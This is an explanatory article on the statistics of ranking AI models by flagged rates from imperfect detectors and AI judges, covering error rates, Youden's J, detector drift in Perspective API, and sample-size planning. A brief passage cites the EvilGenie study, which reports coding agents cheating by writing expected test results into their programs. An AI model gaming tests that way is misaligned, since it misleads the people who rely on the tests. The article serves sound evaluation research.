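# Comparing AI models with one imperfect detector: constant errors, noise and optimisation

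## What a detector reports about a model

A detector is a program that labels an AI model's outputs for some property, such as toxicity, falsehood or correctness. Some detectors are small classifiers trained for that one decision. Others are general-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, prompted to act as judges. Evaluators rely on detectors because there are too many outputs for people to read. Comparing thirty models on five thousand prompts each, for example, means labelling 150,000 outputs. Evaluators usually report the percentage of each model's outputs that the detector labels as having the property, and rank the models by that percentage.

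### Detectors in current use

The company Vectara has long compared how often AI models hallucinate when summarising, meaning that they make statements the source text does not support. It gives every model the same articles and the same instruction to summarise them. Its own detector, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), then scores each summary between 0 and 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that count as one. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and reports them separately, so that a model cannot improve its rank unnoticed by declining the hard articles. In the late 2025 edition, which uses more than 7,700 articles, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, while the newer and stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%.

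*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier edition of Vectara's leaderboard, which had by then tested over 130 models. It also mentions two rival leaderboards. Galileo's Hallucination Index uses a single AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and FACTS Grounding combines the verdicts of three judges from different companies.

Safety testing has a similar number, the attack success rate. Testers send a model harmful requests, often disguised to get around its training, and a judge decides whether the model complied in each response. The judge may be a person, a language model, or a crude rule that searches the response for certain phrases. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers routinely use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another.

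AI judges also grade answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that it is common to summarise a model's performance by the fraction of its responses that the judge marks "correct". In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) used an AI judge to measure how often coding agents cheat, for instance by writing the expected test results into the program. They checked the judge against human review and found it highly effective in unambiguous cases.

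### Four counts and the rates they give

All these percentages are calculated from the detector's labels, and the detector can wrongly miss an output that has the property or flag one that lacks it. Suppose that model A writes 1,000 replies, of which 100 are toxic, and a toxicity detector labels all 1,000.

| Model A | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
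| Not toxic | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The *true rate* is the share of outputs that really have the property, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The *flagged rate* is the share the detector flags, here 170 in 1,000, or 17%. An evaluator who relies on the detector alone sees only the bottom row of the table.

Two more rates describe the detector's mistakes. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the detector flags an output that has the property, which in the example is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the probability that it flags an output that lacks the property, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Many papers instead give *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate. *Youden's J*, a standard summary of how well a test discriminates, is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a useless one that flags both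 kinds of output equally often. In the example, J is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

These invented figures are close to real ones. Tamber and colleagues built an AI judge, FaithJudge, which receives human-annotated summaries of the same article before it labels a new one. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of 750 human-labelled summaries. The judge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with an outright hallucination, a sensitivity of 81%, and 27 of the 203 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 13%. That makes J about 0.68.

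Most of the detectors in the same study did worse. Tamber and colleagues report *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, and J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. No existing method averaged as much as 78% over their four test sets, so none reached an average J of 0.56. The open version of HHEM, the detector behind Vectara's leaderboard at the time, averaged 65.8% when applied to whole summaries, a J of about 0.32. FaithBench lowers that average somewhat unfairly, because its makers picked articles on which detectors, including HHEM, disagreed.

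Those figures are from early 2025, and newer judges can do better, at least on some tasks. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) tested 29 models with questions about the author's own life, where he could spot every invention himself. Frontier models used as judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 score of 0.93. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are right, and does not by itself give the false-positive rate.

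The 396 and the 203 leave out 151 of the 750 summaries. Annotators called 84 of these "benign", meaning that the summary added something true that the article did not contain, and 67 "questionable". The results depend on whether these 151 count as hallucinations. If they don't, the true hallucination rate over all 750 summaries is 53%, and FaithJudge's false-positive rate rises to 28%, because it flagged many of them. If they do, the true rate is 73%, the false-positive rate stays at 13%, and sensitivity falls to 72%. FaithJudge flagged 56% of the summaries whichever definition is used. A detector therefore has no error rates until somebody defines what it should detect. Chouldechova and colleagues make this complaint about safety testing, where researchers seldom define a harmful response but still report the judge's accuracy.

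### How the flagged rate depends on the true rate

Once the property has a definition, simple arithmetic links the two rates. The detector's flags come from two groups of outputs: those that have the property, which it flags at the rate of its sensitivity, and those that lack it, which it flags at its false-positive rate. Adding the groups gives

> flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

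For model A this is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.17, the 17% shown in the table. Lee and colleagues derive the identity for judges of correctness, and Chouldechova and colleagues derive it for judges of harm. The identity gives the expected rate, and the rate in any one batch of outputs will vary around it.

A second model, B, has a true rate of 6%, so 60 of its 1,000 replies are toxic. If the detector has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on B's replies, it flags 48 of the toxic replies and 94 of the 940 harmless ones, for a flagged rate of 14.2%.

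| | True rate | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flagged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 80 | 90 | 17.0% |
| Model B | 6% | 48 | 94 | 14.2% |

The detector still correctly ranks model A as more toxic than model B, but both flagged rates are far above the true ones, and B's is more than double its true rate. A produces two-thirds more toxic replies than B but is flagged only about a fifth more often. Most of the flags are false, 90 of 170 for A and 94 of 142 for B, even though the detector is right about nine harmless replies in ten. There are so many harmless replies that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the toxic replies do.

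Collecting the terms that contain the true rate puts the identity in a shorter form:

> flagged rate = false-positive rate + J × true rate

On a graph this is a straight line that starts at the false-positive rate and has slope J. A model that never wrote anything toxic would therefore still get a flagged rate of 10% from this detector. If J is 0.7, each extra percentage point of real toxicity adds only 0.7 points to the flagged rate. If J is zero, the line is flat and every model gets the same flagged rate, however toxic its output is.

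The line starts too high and climbs too slowly, so it crosses the true rate at some point. Lee and colleagues calculate that point as the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate (one minus the sensitivity). For the toxicity detector that is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.2), or one third. The detector therefore overstates the problem when the true rate is below 33% and understates it when the true rate is higher. Toxicity, hallucination and cheating are mostly rare in good models, so a detector is more likely to overstate their rates than to understate them.

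When a judge grades correctness, the "positive" label is a right answer, so a high positive rate is good rather than bad. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge accepts a right answer, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its crossing point is 75%, so it overstates the accuracy of models below that level and understates the accuracy of those above it. A model that answers half the questions correctly scores 60%, and one that answers 90% correctly scores 84%. Their extreme case is a judge that accepts every answer, which gives every model a score of 100%. Which label to call positive is a convention, and J does not depend on it. If wrong answers are the positives instead, the first judge has a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and J is still 0.6.

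### A fixed detector and constant error

The calculation for A and B assumes that the detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on *both* models' replies. This is the assumption of *constant error*, which epidemiologists call nondifferential misclassification when they compare groups of patients with an imperfect test. With a *fixed detector*, the evaluator applies the same version, prompt and threshold to every model. An evaluator who keeps good records can guarantee that the detector was fixed, but not that its error was constant, because that depends on how the detector performs on each model's outputs.

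Using the same detector throughout a comparison is still worthwhile. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* announced an upgraded detector and came with a new leaderboard that uses it. If Vectara had scored new models with the upgrade and kept the old models' scores, the ranking would have mixed differences between models with differences between detectors. The prompt matters as much as the version. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) tried three versions of a prompt for an AI judge that assesses a report's stance, and the judge's precision ranged from 17% to 50%. Changing the prompt halfway through a comparison could therefore make two identical models score differently.

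Researchers go further and give their use of the same detector throughout as a reason to trust the comparison. The main measurement in Fukui's study is a good example because Fukui took more care than most. Fukui planted contradictions in long documents, such as a cap on liability in one section that a clause elsewhere cancels, and tested whether ten models would find them. One AI judge, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, scored the reports from all ten, "so that the measuring instrument does not vary with the system measured". Fukui also gave the judge an answer key and asked it a narrow factual question, whether the report identified the specific conflict. This is a stronger safeguard than using one judge throughout, because a narrow question leaves less room for mistakes of any kind.

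But the scoring procedure also cut every report at 8,000 characters, which may have affected the ten models differently. If a report names the contradiction only after that point, the judge never receives the passage and records a miss. Sensitivity would then be lower for a model that writes longer reports, even though the detector is the same. Fukui acknowledges that the cut limits comparisons between providers whose reports differ in length.

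Flagged rates alone are not enough to establish whether a detector's error is constant across models. If a detector flags hallucinated summaries at least as often as clean ones, its false-positive rate cannot exceed its flagged rate. In Vectara's figures, that means HHEM's false-positive rate can hardly exceed 3.3% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries but could be as high as 13.6% on Gemini 3 Pro's. If sensitivity were 80%, a false-positive rate of 3% on Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would imply a true hallucination rate of about 14%, while a false-positive rate of 12% would imply a little over 2%. Both combinations would produce the published 13.6%, and finding out which is right would require human labels.

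Chouldechova and colleagues give a worked example in which a fixed judge finds a difference between two systems that both comply with harmful requests 50% of the time. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from each system, yet the expected attack success rate based on its labels is 46% for one and 60% for the other. This gap follows from the identity because the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate are 76% and 16% on the first system's responses, but 90% and 30% on the second's. The judge is more likely to label the second system's responses harmful, whether or not they are. J is 0.6 in both cases, so the evaluator could not have detected the problem from overall accuracy or J.

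## The argument that constant errors cancel

An evaluator who ranks models by flagged rate usually knows that the detector makes mistakes. The common defence is that it makes the same mistakes on every model, so they cancel in the comparison. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. The detector did not change between models.
2. Its sensitivity and false-positive rate are the same on every model's outputs.
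3. J is positive, meaning that the detector flags outputs with the property more often than outputs without it.
4. Nobody selected, tuned or trained any of the models with the detector.

The conclusion is that flagged rates put the models in their true order, apart from the sampling noise in any finite batch of outputs.

### Deriving the result

The proof starts from the identity in the previous section: a model's flagged rate is the false-positive rate plus J times its true rate. Premise 2 gives models A and B the same false-positive rate and the same J, so subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

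> flagged rate of A − flagged rate of B
> = (false-positive rate + J × true rate of A) − (false-positive rate + J × true rate of B)
> = J × (true rate of A − true rate of B)

The false-positive rate cancels, but J remains as a multiplier. Because J is positive, the flagged difference has the same sign as the true one. This holds for every pair of models, so the flagged rates put any number of models in the same order as the true rates.

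The algebra uses only premises 2 and 3. Premises 1 and 4 are on the list because premise 2 is hard to believe without them. A detector that changed halfway has two sets of error rates, and a model trained to lower its score may learn to write outputs that the detector misses. But premises 1 and 4 don't guarantee premise 2, as the worked example from Chouldechova and colleagues showed with a fixed judge.

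Premise 3 requires only that the detector be better than chance, but on hard material even that can be in doubt. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. The judge's J was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.25. A J of 0.09 would shrink a true difference of ten percentage points to less than one point, and a negative J would reverse the order.

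### What survives for models A and B

The toxicity detector from the previous section has a J of 0.7, and for the two models it gives these figures:

| | Model A | Model B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 6% | 4 points | 1.67 |
| Flagged rate | 17.0% | 14.2% | 2.8 points | 1.20 |

A still ranks above B, but the measured gap is 2.8 points (0.7 × 4) instead of the true 4. Since J cannot exceed 1, constant error never makes a gap look wider than it is, so the evaluator can conclude that A's true rate is at least 2.8 points higher than B's.

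Constant errors also preserve comparisons between gaps. If a third model, C, has a true rate of 4%, its flagged rate is 12.8%. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C in both the true rates and the flagged rates, because each flagged gap is J times the true gap.

Subtracting one model's measured rate from the other's removes the false-positive rate that the two models share, but dividing one by the other leaves it in both the numerator and the denominator, where it pulls the ratio towards 1.

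Claims such as "halved" or "30% fewer" are ratios, so they fail in the same way. Suppose a developer halves A's true toxicity rate, from 10% to 5%. The flagged rate falls from 17% to 13.5%, a drop of only 21%. A 30% drop in the flagged rate, to 11.9%, would mean that the true rate had fallen to 2.7%, a drop of 73%. No improvement could halve A's flagged rate, because this detector flags 10% of the output of a model that is never toxic.

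These errors all understate the change, so "at least 30% fewer" would be a safe claim under constant error. But this doesn't help much when comparing two safety methods by their percentage reductions. For example, one method might cut toxicity from 40% to 24% in a crude model, while another cuts it from 4% to 1% in a good one. The true reductions are 40% and 75%, but the flagged rates fall from 38% to 26.8% and from 12.8% to 10.7%, which are reductions of 29% and 16%. The second method is better by this measure but looks worse, even though all four flagged rates are in the right order.

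"Halved" can be taken literally in one case, when the detector has no false positives. CTSpedia's *Measurement Bias*, a teaching page for clinical researchers, points out that missed cases do not distort ratios if specificity is 100%. The flagged rate is then sensitivity times the true rate, and sensitivity cancels in the division. A detector that misses half of all toxic replies would still report the correct ratio between two models.

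A few false positives distort the observed ratio far more when the property is rare. In *Example of Misclassification Bias*, Martin compares two groups with disease rates of 5% and 2.5%, a true ratio of 2, using a test with 90% sensitivity. By the identity, lowering the specificity from 100% to 95% reduces the observed ratio to about 1.3 (Martin reads 1.2 off a published chart). The failures that evaluators look for in good models typically occur at rates of a few percent, and few detectors have a specificity as high as 95%.

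When a judge grades correctness, the wrong answers it accepts (its false positives) distort ratios of accuracy, while the right answers it rejects distort ratios of error rates. Lee and colleagues describe a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A model that improves from 80% to 90% correct has halved its errors, but this judge would score it at 78% and then 84%. Its apparent error rate would fall from 22% to 16%, or by about a quarter.

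### Why the flags themselves get less reliable

Even when the detector's error rates are constant, its flags are less often correct for a less toxic model, because that model produces fewer toxic replies to catch and slightly more harmless ones to flag by mistake. The detector's flags are correct 47% of the time for A and 34% for B. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the detector would correctly flag 8 replies in 1,000 and wrongly flag 99, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

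This can mislead an evaluator who spot-checks the detector by reading only the replies it flagged. Nearly half of A's flagged replies are toxic but only a third of B's, even though the detector has the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both. The evaluator could wrongly conclude that the detector is biased against B. An evaluator who instead measured the share of correct flags on A and applied it to B would estimate that 67 of B's replies were correctly flagged, when the true number is 48. A spot check of the flags alone therefore cannot confirm or refute premise 2. The evaluator also needs to know how many toxic and non-toxic replies the detector did not flag.

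### Numerical scores and head-to-head judges

Many detectors return a score instead of a yes or no, and evaluators compare the models' average scores. *Information bias*, a textbook chapter from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, models the measured value as a constant, plus a multiple of the true value, plus random error. It calls the constant the location bias and the multiplier the scale bias. An AI judge that gives every model half a point too much has only a location bias, which cancels when the evaluator subtracts one average from another. A judge whose score rises by only 0.6 for each real point of quality has a scale bias, which shrinks every difference, as J does.

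The chapter's example comes from a study of diet questionnaires, where both biases apply to the logarithm of protein intake. Men who ate 68 grams of protein a day reported 55 on average, and men who ate 158 reported 97. The questionnaire put the two groups in the right order but reduced the ratio between them from 2.3 to 1.8.

Other judges see answers from two models side by side and pick the better one. Fiedler notes that the same identity applies, with the share of pairs in which people prefer model A's answer taking the place of the true rate. But there is only one rate, so the evaluator can't cancel the false-positive rate by subtraction. The evaluator instead checks whether A wins more than half the time. In general, this gives the right winner only if the judge is wrong as often when people prefer A as when they prefer B. A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time whichever answer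 they prefer will turn a true win rate of 60% into 56%, which is too low but still above half.

If the judge is biased towards A, its verdict can be wrong even when the judge's error rates are constant. Suppose it picks A in 90% of the pairs where people prefer A, and in 30% of the pairs where they prefer B. If people prefer A in 45% of all pairs, the judge will pick A in 57%. One remedy is to compare every model with the same baseline model, then subtract one model's win rate from another's. The bias cancels if the judge's error rates are the same for each model.

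### The result in epidemiology

Epidemiologists derived this result in the 1950s and 1960s for surveys and medical tests. Bross (1954), in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables*, examined how misclassifying people affects the conclusions of ordinary significance tests. In one example, which resembles a modern detector, researchers running a large mental health survey cannot arrange a psychiatric diagnosis for everyone. They build a questionnaire scale from a subsample of known cases and non-cases, then classify everyone else by whether they score above a cut-off.

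Gullen, Bearman and Johnson, in *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), give the formula derived above and credit it to a 1956 paper by Rubin, Rosenbaum and Cobb on interview data. In their version, the apparent difference between two disease rates is the true difference multiplied by J, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. They assume that the error rates are the same in both populations, say New York and Chicago, and that nobody is counted in the wrong population.

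They find "some comfort" in the result, because this kind of misclassification can hide a real difference between models but not exaggerate one. They add that models stay in the right order if each error rate is below 50%, though they acknowledge that this condition is stricter than necessary. A detector that misses 60% of toxic replies but flags only 5% of harmless ones has a J of 0.35 and still ranks models correctly.

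Most of their paper deals with people counted in the wrong group, such as smokers recorded as non-smokers. If half the sample smokes and every kind of error has a rate of 10%, the apparent difference is 64% of the real one. People comparing AI models avoid this error because they know which model wrote each output.

The result became a rule of thumb that nondifferential misclassification biases a study "towards the null", meaning towards finding no difference. Later papers showed how often researchers applied the rule too broadly. Jurek, Greenland and colleagues (2005), in *Proper interpretation of non-differential misclassification effects*, stress that it describes the average over many repetitions of a study, not the result of any single one. They simulated studies of 10,000 people, half of them exposed to something that raised a risk from 1% to 1.5%, with exposure recorded at 80% sensitivity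 and 80% specificity. The estimated effect was too large in 19% of the runs and in the wrong direction in 9%.

A more serious limit is that the error rates have to be exactly equal. *How far from non-differential does exposure or disease misclassification have to be* gives examples in which they are only approximately equal and the bias no longer runs reliably towards the null. If the detector's false-positive rate on model B's replies were only three percentage points higher, at 13% instead of 10%, B's flagged rate would rise to 17.0%, the same as model A's.

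Sensitivity matters much less at these low rates. Even if the detector caught all of B's toxic replies, B's flagged rate would be 15.4%, still below A's. *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias in the Difference* (1975) examined realistic error rates for medical screening and likewise traced most of the bias to false positives, especially to the difference between the two groups' false-positive rates. Someone with a small budget for testing premise 2 should therefore start with the harmless outputs.

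The rule also depends on there being only two categories. Dosemeci, Wacholder and Lubin (1990), in *Does nondifferential misclassification of exposure always bias a true effect*, constructed examples with several levels of exposure in which constant error exaggerated the effect at an intermediate level or reversed the overall trend. A detector with three labels can have a similar problem. Suppose it labels 70% of mildly toxic replies and 50% of severely toxic replies "mild", and never flags a harmless reply. One model writes 10% mild replies and no severe ones, while another writes 8% mild and 10% severe. The detector reports 7% mild replies for the first model and 10.6% for the second, even though the first writes more of them.

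Cut-offs are a further problem. Both Jurek and colleagues and IARC warn that sorting a continuous measurement into categories can turn constant error into differential error. Vectara's detector does this sorting when it counts every summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. Suppose the random error in its score follows the same pattern for every model. The error will seldom push a summary across the cut-off if a model's summaries are all either clearly faithful or clearly wrong, but it often will if they are mostly borderline. Two such models then have different sensitivities and false-positive rates, even though the scoring is not biased towards either. So an evaluator who has good reason to think the *score* has the same error pattern for all models still has not established premise 2 for the flagged rate.

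### When the detector changes: Perspective API

Premise 1 should be the easiest to satisfy, but researchers who use someone else's detector can violate it without noticing. The best-documented case is Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. It became a standard tool for measuring how toxic language models are, and researchers counted scores above 0.5 as toxic.

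In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) sent old texts back to the service to check whether their scores had changed. They first tested RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences. Its makers had scored the sentences before September 2020 and chosen 25,000 from each quarter of the scale. By February 2023, only about 5,000 of the same sentences scored in the top quarter, and nearly 49,000 scored in the bottom quarter. The number of toxic prompts (the opening halves of the sentences) had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

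About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The comparison doesn't show which version was more accurate, because the older one may have had too many false positives or the newer one may miss more toxic prompts. That uncertainty hardly matters for ranking models. Suppose an update halves a detector's false-positive rate from 10% to 5% and leaves its sensitivity at 80%. A model with a true rate of 10% scores 17% before the update, and an identical model scores 12.5% after it. This spurious gap of 4.5 points is wider than the real gap between A and B, and it favours whichever model the evaluator tested later.

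HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University, had this problem because its maintainers added models over time and kept each one's original toxicity score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, producing 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0% and moved from 35th place to 23rd. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models moved past it. The least toxic models were barely affected, but scores further down were so close that a shift of under two percentage points could move a model past a dozen others. Under the cancellation argument, the order of the models is the one thing that should be preserved, but here the same outputs produced two different orders.

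Research on reducing toxicity had the same weakness, since papers often copied their baselines' scores from earlier papers. One method, UDDIA, had a published score of 33.2%, which was the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. The same text scored 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues resubmitted it, a few months after a leading conference had accepted the UDDIA paper. Compared with the other methods, UDDIA also looked worse than in the published results, while an older method, DAPT, looked better. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain a change of this size, and the service's maintainers had said they could not notify users of every update.

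For living benchmarks, they propose a control set, a fixed collection of texts that the evaluator sends to the detector whenever a new model joins. If the scores on the control set change, the evaluator rescores every earlier model or marks its results as outdated. This method directly tests premise 1 and needs no human labels, only the saved texts and outputs. It cannot test premise 2, because even a perfectly stable detector may treat two models differently.

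Rescoring also requires the detector to still be available. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close after December 31, 2026, with no direct help for users migrating to an alternative. After that date nobody will be able to put a new model on the same scale as the old ones, or check whether two published Perspective scores came from the same version. Evaluators who call a commercial AI judge over the internet run the same risk whenever its provider updates or withdraws the model. They can avoid it by using a downloadable detector and keeping a copy with the outputs it scored.

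## Random noise and the sample size it demands

The cancellation argument concerns expected flagged rates, but an evaluator sees only the rates in a finite batch. With 200 replies from each model, the less toxic model B will look worse than A about one time in five. Before trusting a ranking, the evaluator needs to know how many replies would make such a reversal unlikely.

### Where the noise comes from

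Chance affects a flagged rate in three ways. A different sample of prompts might have produced fewer toxic replies. A model's reply to the same prompt varies, because language models generate text partly at random. And an AI judge may give a different verdict on the same reply the second time.

Suppose the evaluator uses n prompts, collects k replies to each and asks for r verdicts on each reply. If the draws are independent, the variance of the flagged rate (the standard measure of random spread) is

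> prompt variance / n + reply variance / (n × k) + verdict variance / (n × k × r)

Adding prompts shrinks all three terms because independent errors increasingly offset each other. Repeating verdicts shrinks only the last term. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar decomposition and adds a term for the choice of judge, which no number of prompts or replies can reduce.

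The prompt term matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the prompts used. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Error bars based only on reruns leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) describes two models that get 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions right. Even if each model repeats its own answers on every rerun, another 100 questions could easily reverse their order.

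The omission affects published rankings. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of coding agents, reports intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks. These intervals do not overlap for 4 of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs each agent, and they then overlapped for all 16 pairs.

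### Why more data does not remove bias

Bias is an error with the same expected size in every batch, so averaging leaves it unchanged. Suppose the toxicity detector has a false-positive rate of 10% on A's replies but 14% on B's. B's expected flagged rate is 18.0%, one percentage point above A's, although B is less toxic. With 1,000 replies per model, the gap has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1.7 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 100,000 replies per model, the standard error is 0.17 points, and the evaluator will almost certainly conclude, wrongly, that B is more toxic.

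Messing showed the same effect with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Three AI judges scored the answers with five versions of the prompt, and Messing took the average over all the combinations as the target. With 100 matches, 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target reasonably close to 95% of the time. With 2,000 matches, they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the average for that one combination.

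### The cost of an imperfect detector

Even a detector with constant error makes a comparison more expensive, because it shrinks the gap that the evaluator has to find. The usual standard for planning a study is a 5% significance level and 80% power. The first means that two equally toxic models will appear to differ in only 5% of studies, and the second means that a real difference of the expected size will show up in 80%. If each model answers its own random sample of prompts once, the number of outputs needed per model is approximately

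> 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two flagged rates, and 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842, the values for 5% significance and 80% power. With a perfect detector, a and b are the true rates of 10% and 6%, and the formula gives about 720 outputs per model. With the toxicity detector they are 17.0% and 14.2%, and it gives about 2,630.

Two effects produce this increase. The detector multiplies the gap by J, and the sample size formula has the square of the gap in its denominator, so the sample grows by a factor of 1/J². For a J of 0.7, that factor is 2.04, which alone would bring the sample to about 1,470. The false positives also move both rates closer to 50%, where yes-or-no data vary most, and this raises the variance, and therefore the sample, by a factor of 1.8.

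Detectors with the same J can therefore have very different costs:

| Detector | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Flagged rates of A and B | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 1 | 10.0% and 6.0% | 720 |
| Misses only | 70% | 0% | 0.7 | 7.0% and 4.2% | 1,050 |
| Toxicity detector | 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 17.0% and 14.2% | 2,630 |
| False positives only | 100% | 30% | 0.7 | 37.0% and 34.2% | 4,590 |

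The detector that misses cases but produces no false positives needs a smaller sample than 1/J² would suggest, because misses lower both models' flagged rates, which reduces the variance. For rare properties, an evaluator who can adjust the threshold should usually accept more misses to get fewer false positives.

Halving the gap between two models' true rates roughly quadruples the sample needed to separate them. Separating true rates of 10% and 9% would take about 13,500 outputs per model with a perfect detector and 44,500 with the toxicity detector. With 7,700 outputs per model, about as many as on Vectara's leaderboard, the toxicity detector could reliably separate models with true rates near 10% only if those rates were at least about 2.4 percentage points apart.

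### Scoring both models on the same prompts

Evaluators can often reduce the required sample size by giving both models the same prompts and analysing the difference on each one. Some prompts get flagged responses from almost any model, so a sample with many of them raises both models' flagged rates. Subtracting one rate from the other removes this shared increase. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B), where the covariance measures how much the two models' results rise and fall together. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) is the usual reference for applying such methods to language models.

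Wang measured how much pairing helps on tests that grade answers as right or wrong. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance without pairing, and by 8 points with it. The gain is modest because pairing removes only the variation that the models share, and the randomness in each model's own answers is usually larger. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers per problem lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

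Detector errors can remove most of the percentage saving from pairing. Suppose that 42 prompts in 1,000 draw a toxic reply from both A and B, compared with 6 if their failures were unrelated. With a perfect detector, pairing cuts the required number of prompts from 720 to about 370. With the toxicity detector, the number falls only from 2,630 to about 2,280 if the detector's mistakes on the two models' replies are unrelated. Imperfect detection multiplies the covariance by J², and the false positives add noise that the models don't share. Pairing helps more if the detector tends to make the same mistake on both replies, for example because both quote an offensive word from the prompt.

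Pairing reduces the spread of the measured gap but leaves its expected value unchanged, so it cannot correct a detector's bias. Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics questions, where their true accuracies were 73.8% and 73.5%. Mistral Large judged every test answer five times, and the analysis kept the two models' answers paired. Gemma still scored 4.6 points lower than Qwen under the judge, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 7.8 points.

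### Repeating the detector's verdict

A small classifier normally gives the same text the same score every time, but an AI judge may not. Its consistency depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports that frontier judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts when asked again at temperature 0 or with a random string added to the prompt.

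The amount of noise varies widely between tasks, which the averages hide. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges run at temperature 1 picked the better of two answers, and about 14% of their verdicts would change on a rerun. Many of the 29 questions produced the same verdict every time, while a few came close to an even split. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured judges' agreement with themselves using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 scored 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.51, both well below the usual threshold of 0.8.

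Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that collecting several verdicts on each output and taking the majority is usually a poor use of a labelling budget when the aim is to rank models. They studied classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions and are scored against labels from fallible people. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the work grew out of an experiment with a deliberately noisy image collection, which ranked popular vision models in the same order as the carefully curated ImageNet.

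If each label is correct with probability q, the expected measured gap between two classifiers is 2q − 1 times the true gap. This is the same shrinkage as before, since J equals 2q − 1 when sensitivity and specificity are both q. If q is 80%, a majority vote of three independent labels is right 89.6% of the time, which raises 2q − 1 from 0.6 to 0.79, a factor of 1.32. Because the required sample size depends on the square of the gap, labelling each item three times helps about as much as having 1.7 times as many items with one label each, but it takes three times as many labels per item. With three labels, the factor never exceeds 1.5, so the gain is never more than the equivalent of 2.25 times as many items.

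Dorner and Hardt prove that, once the budget is large enough, one label per item ranks two classifiers more reliably than a majority vote over any larger odd number of labels. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically, and one label per item was consistently best. The theorem assumes that labels are independent and better than chance on every item, that label errors don't favour the worse classifier, and that differences in difficulty between items don't make majority voting help the better classifier disproportionately. Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for evaluators who need a precise accuracy figure rather than a ranking, and for cases where unlabelled items are expensive.

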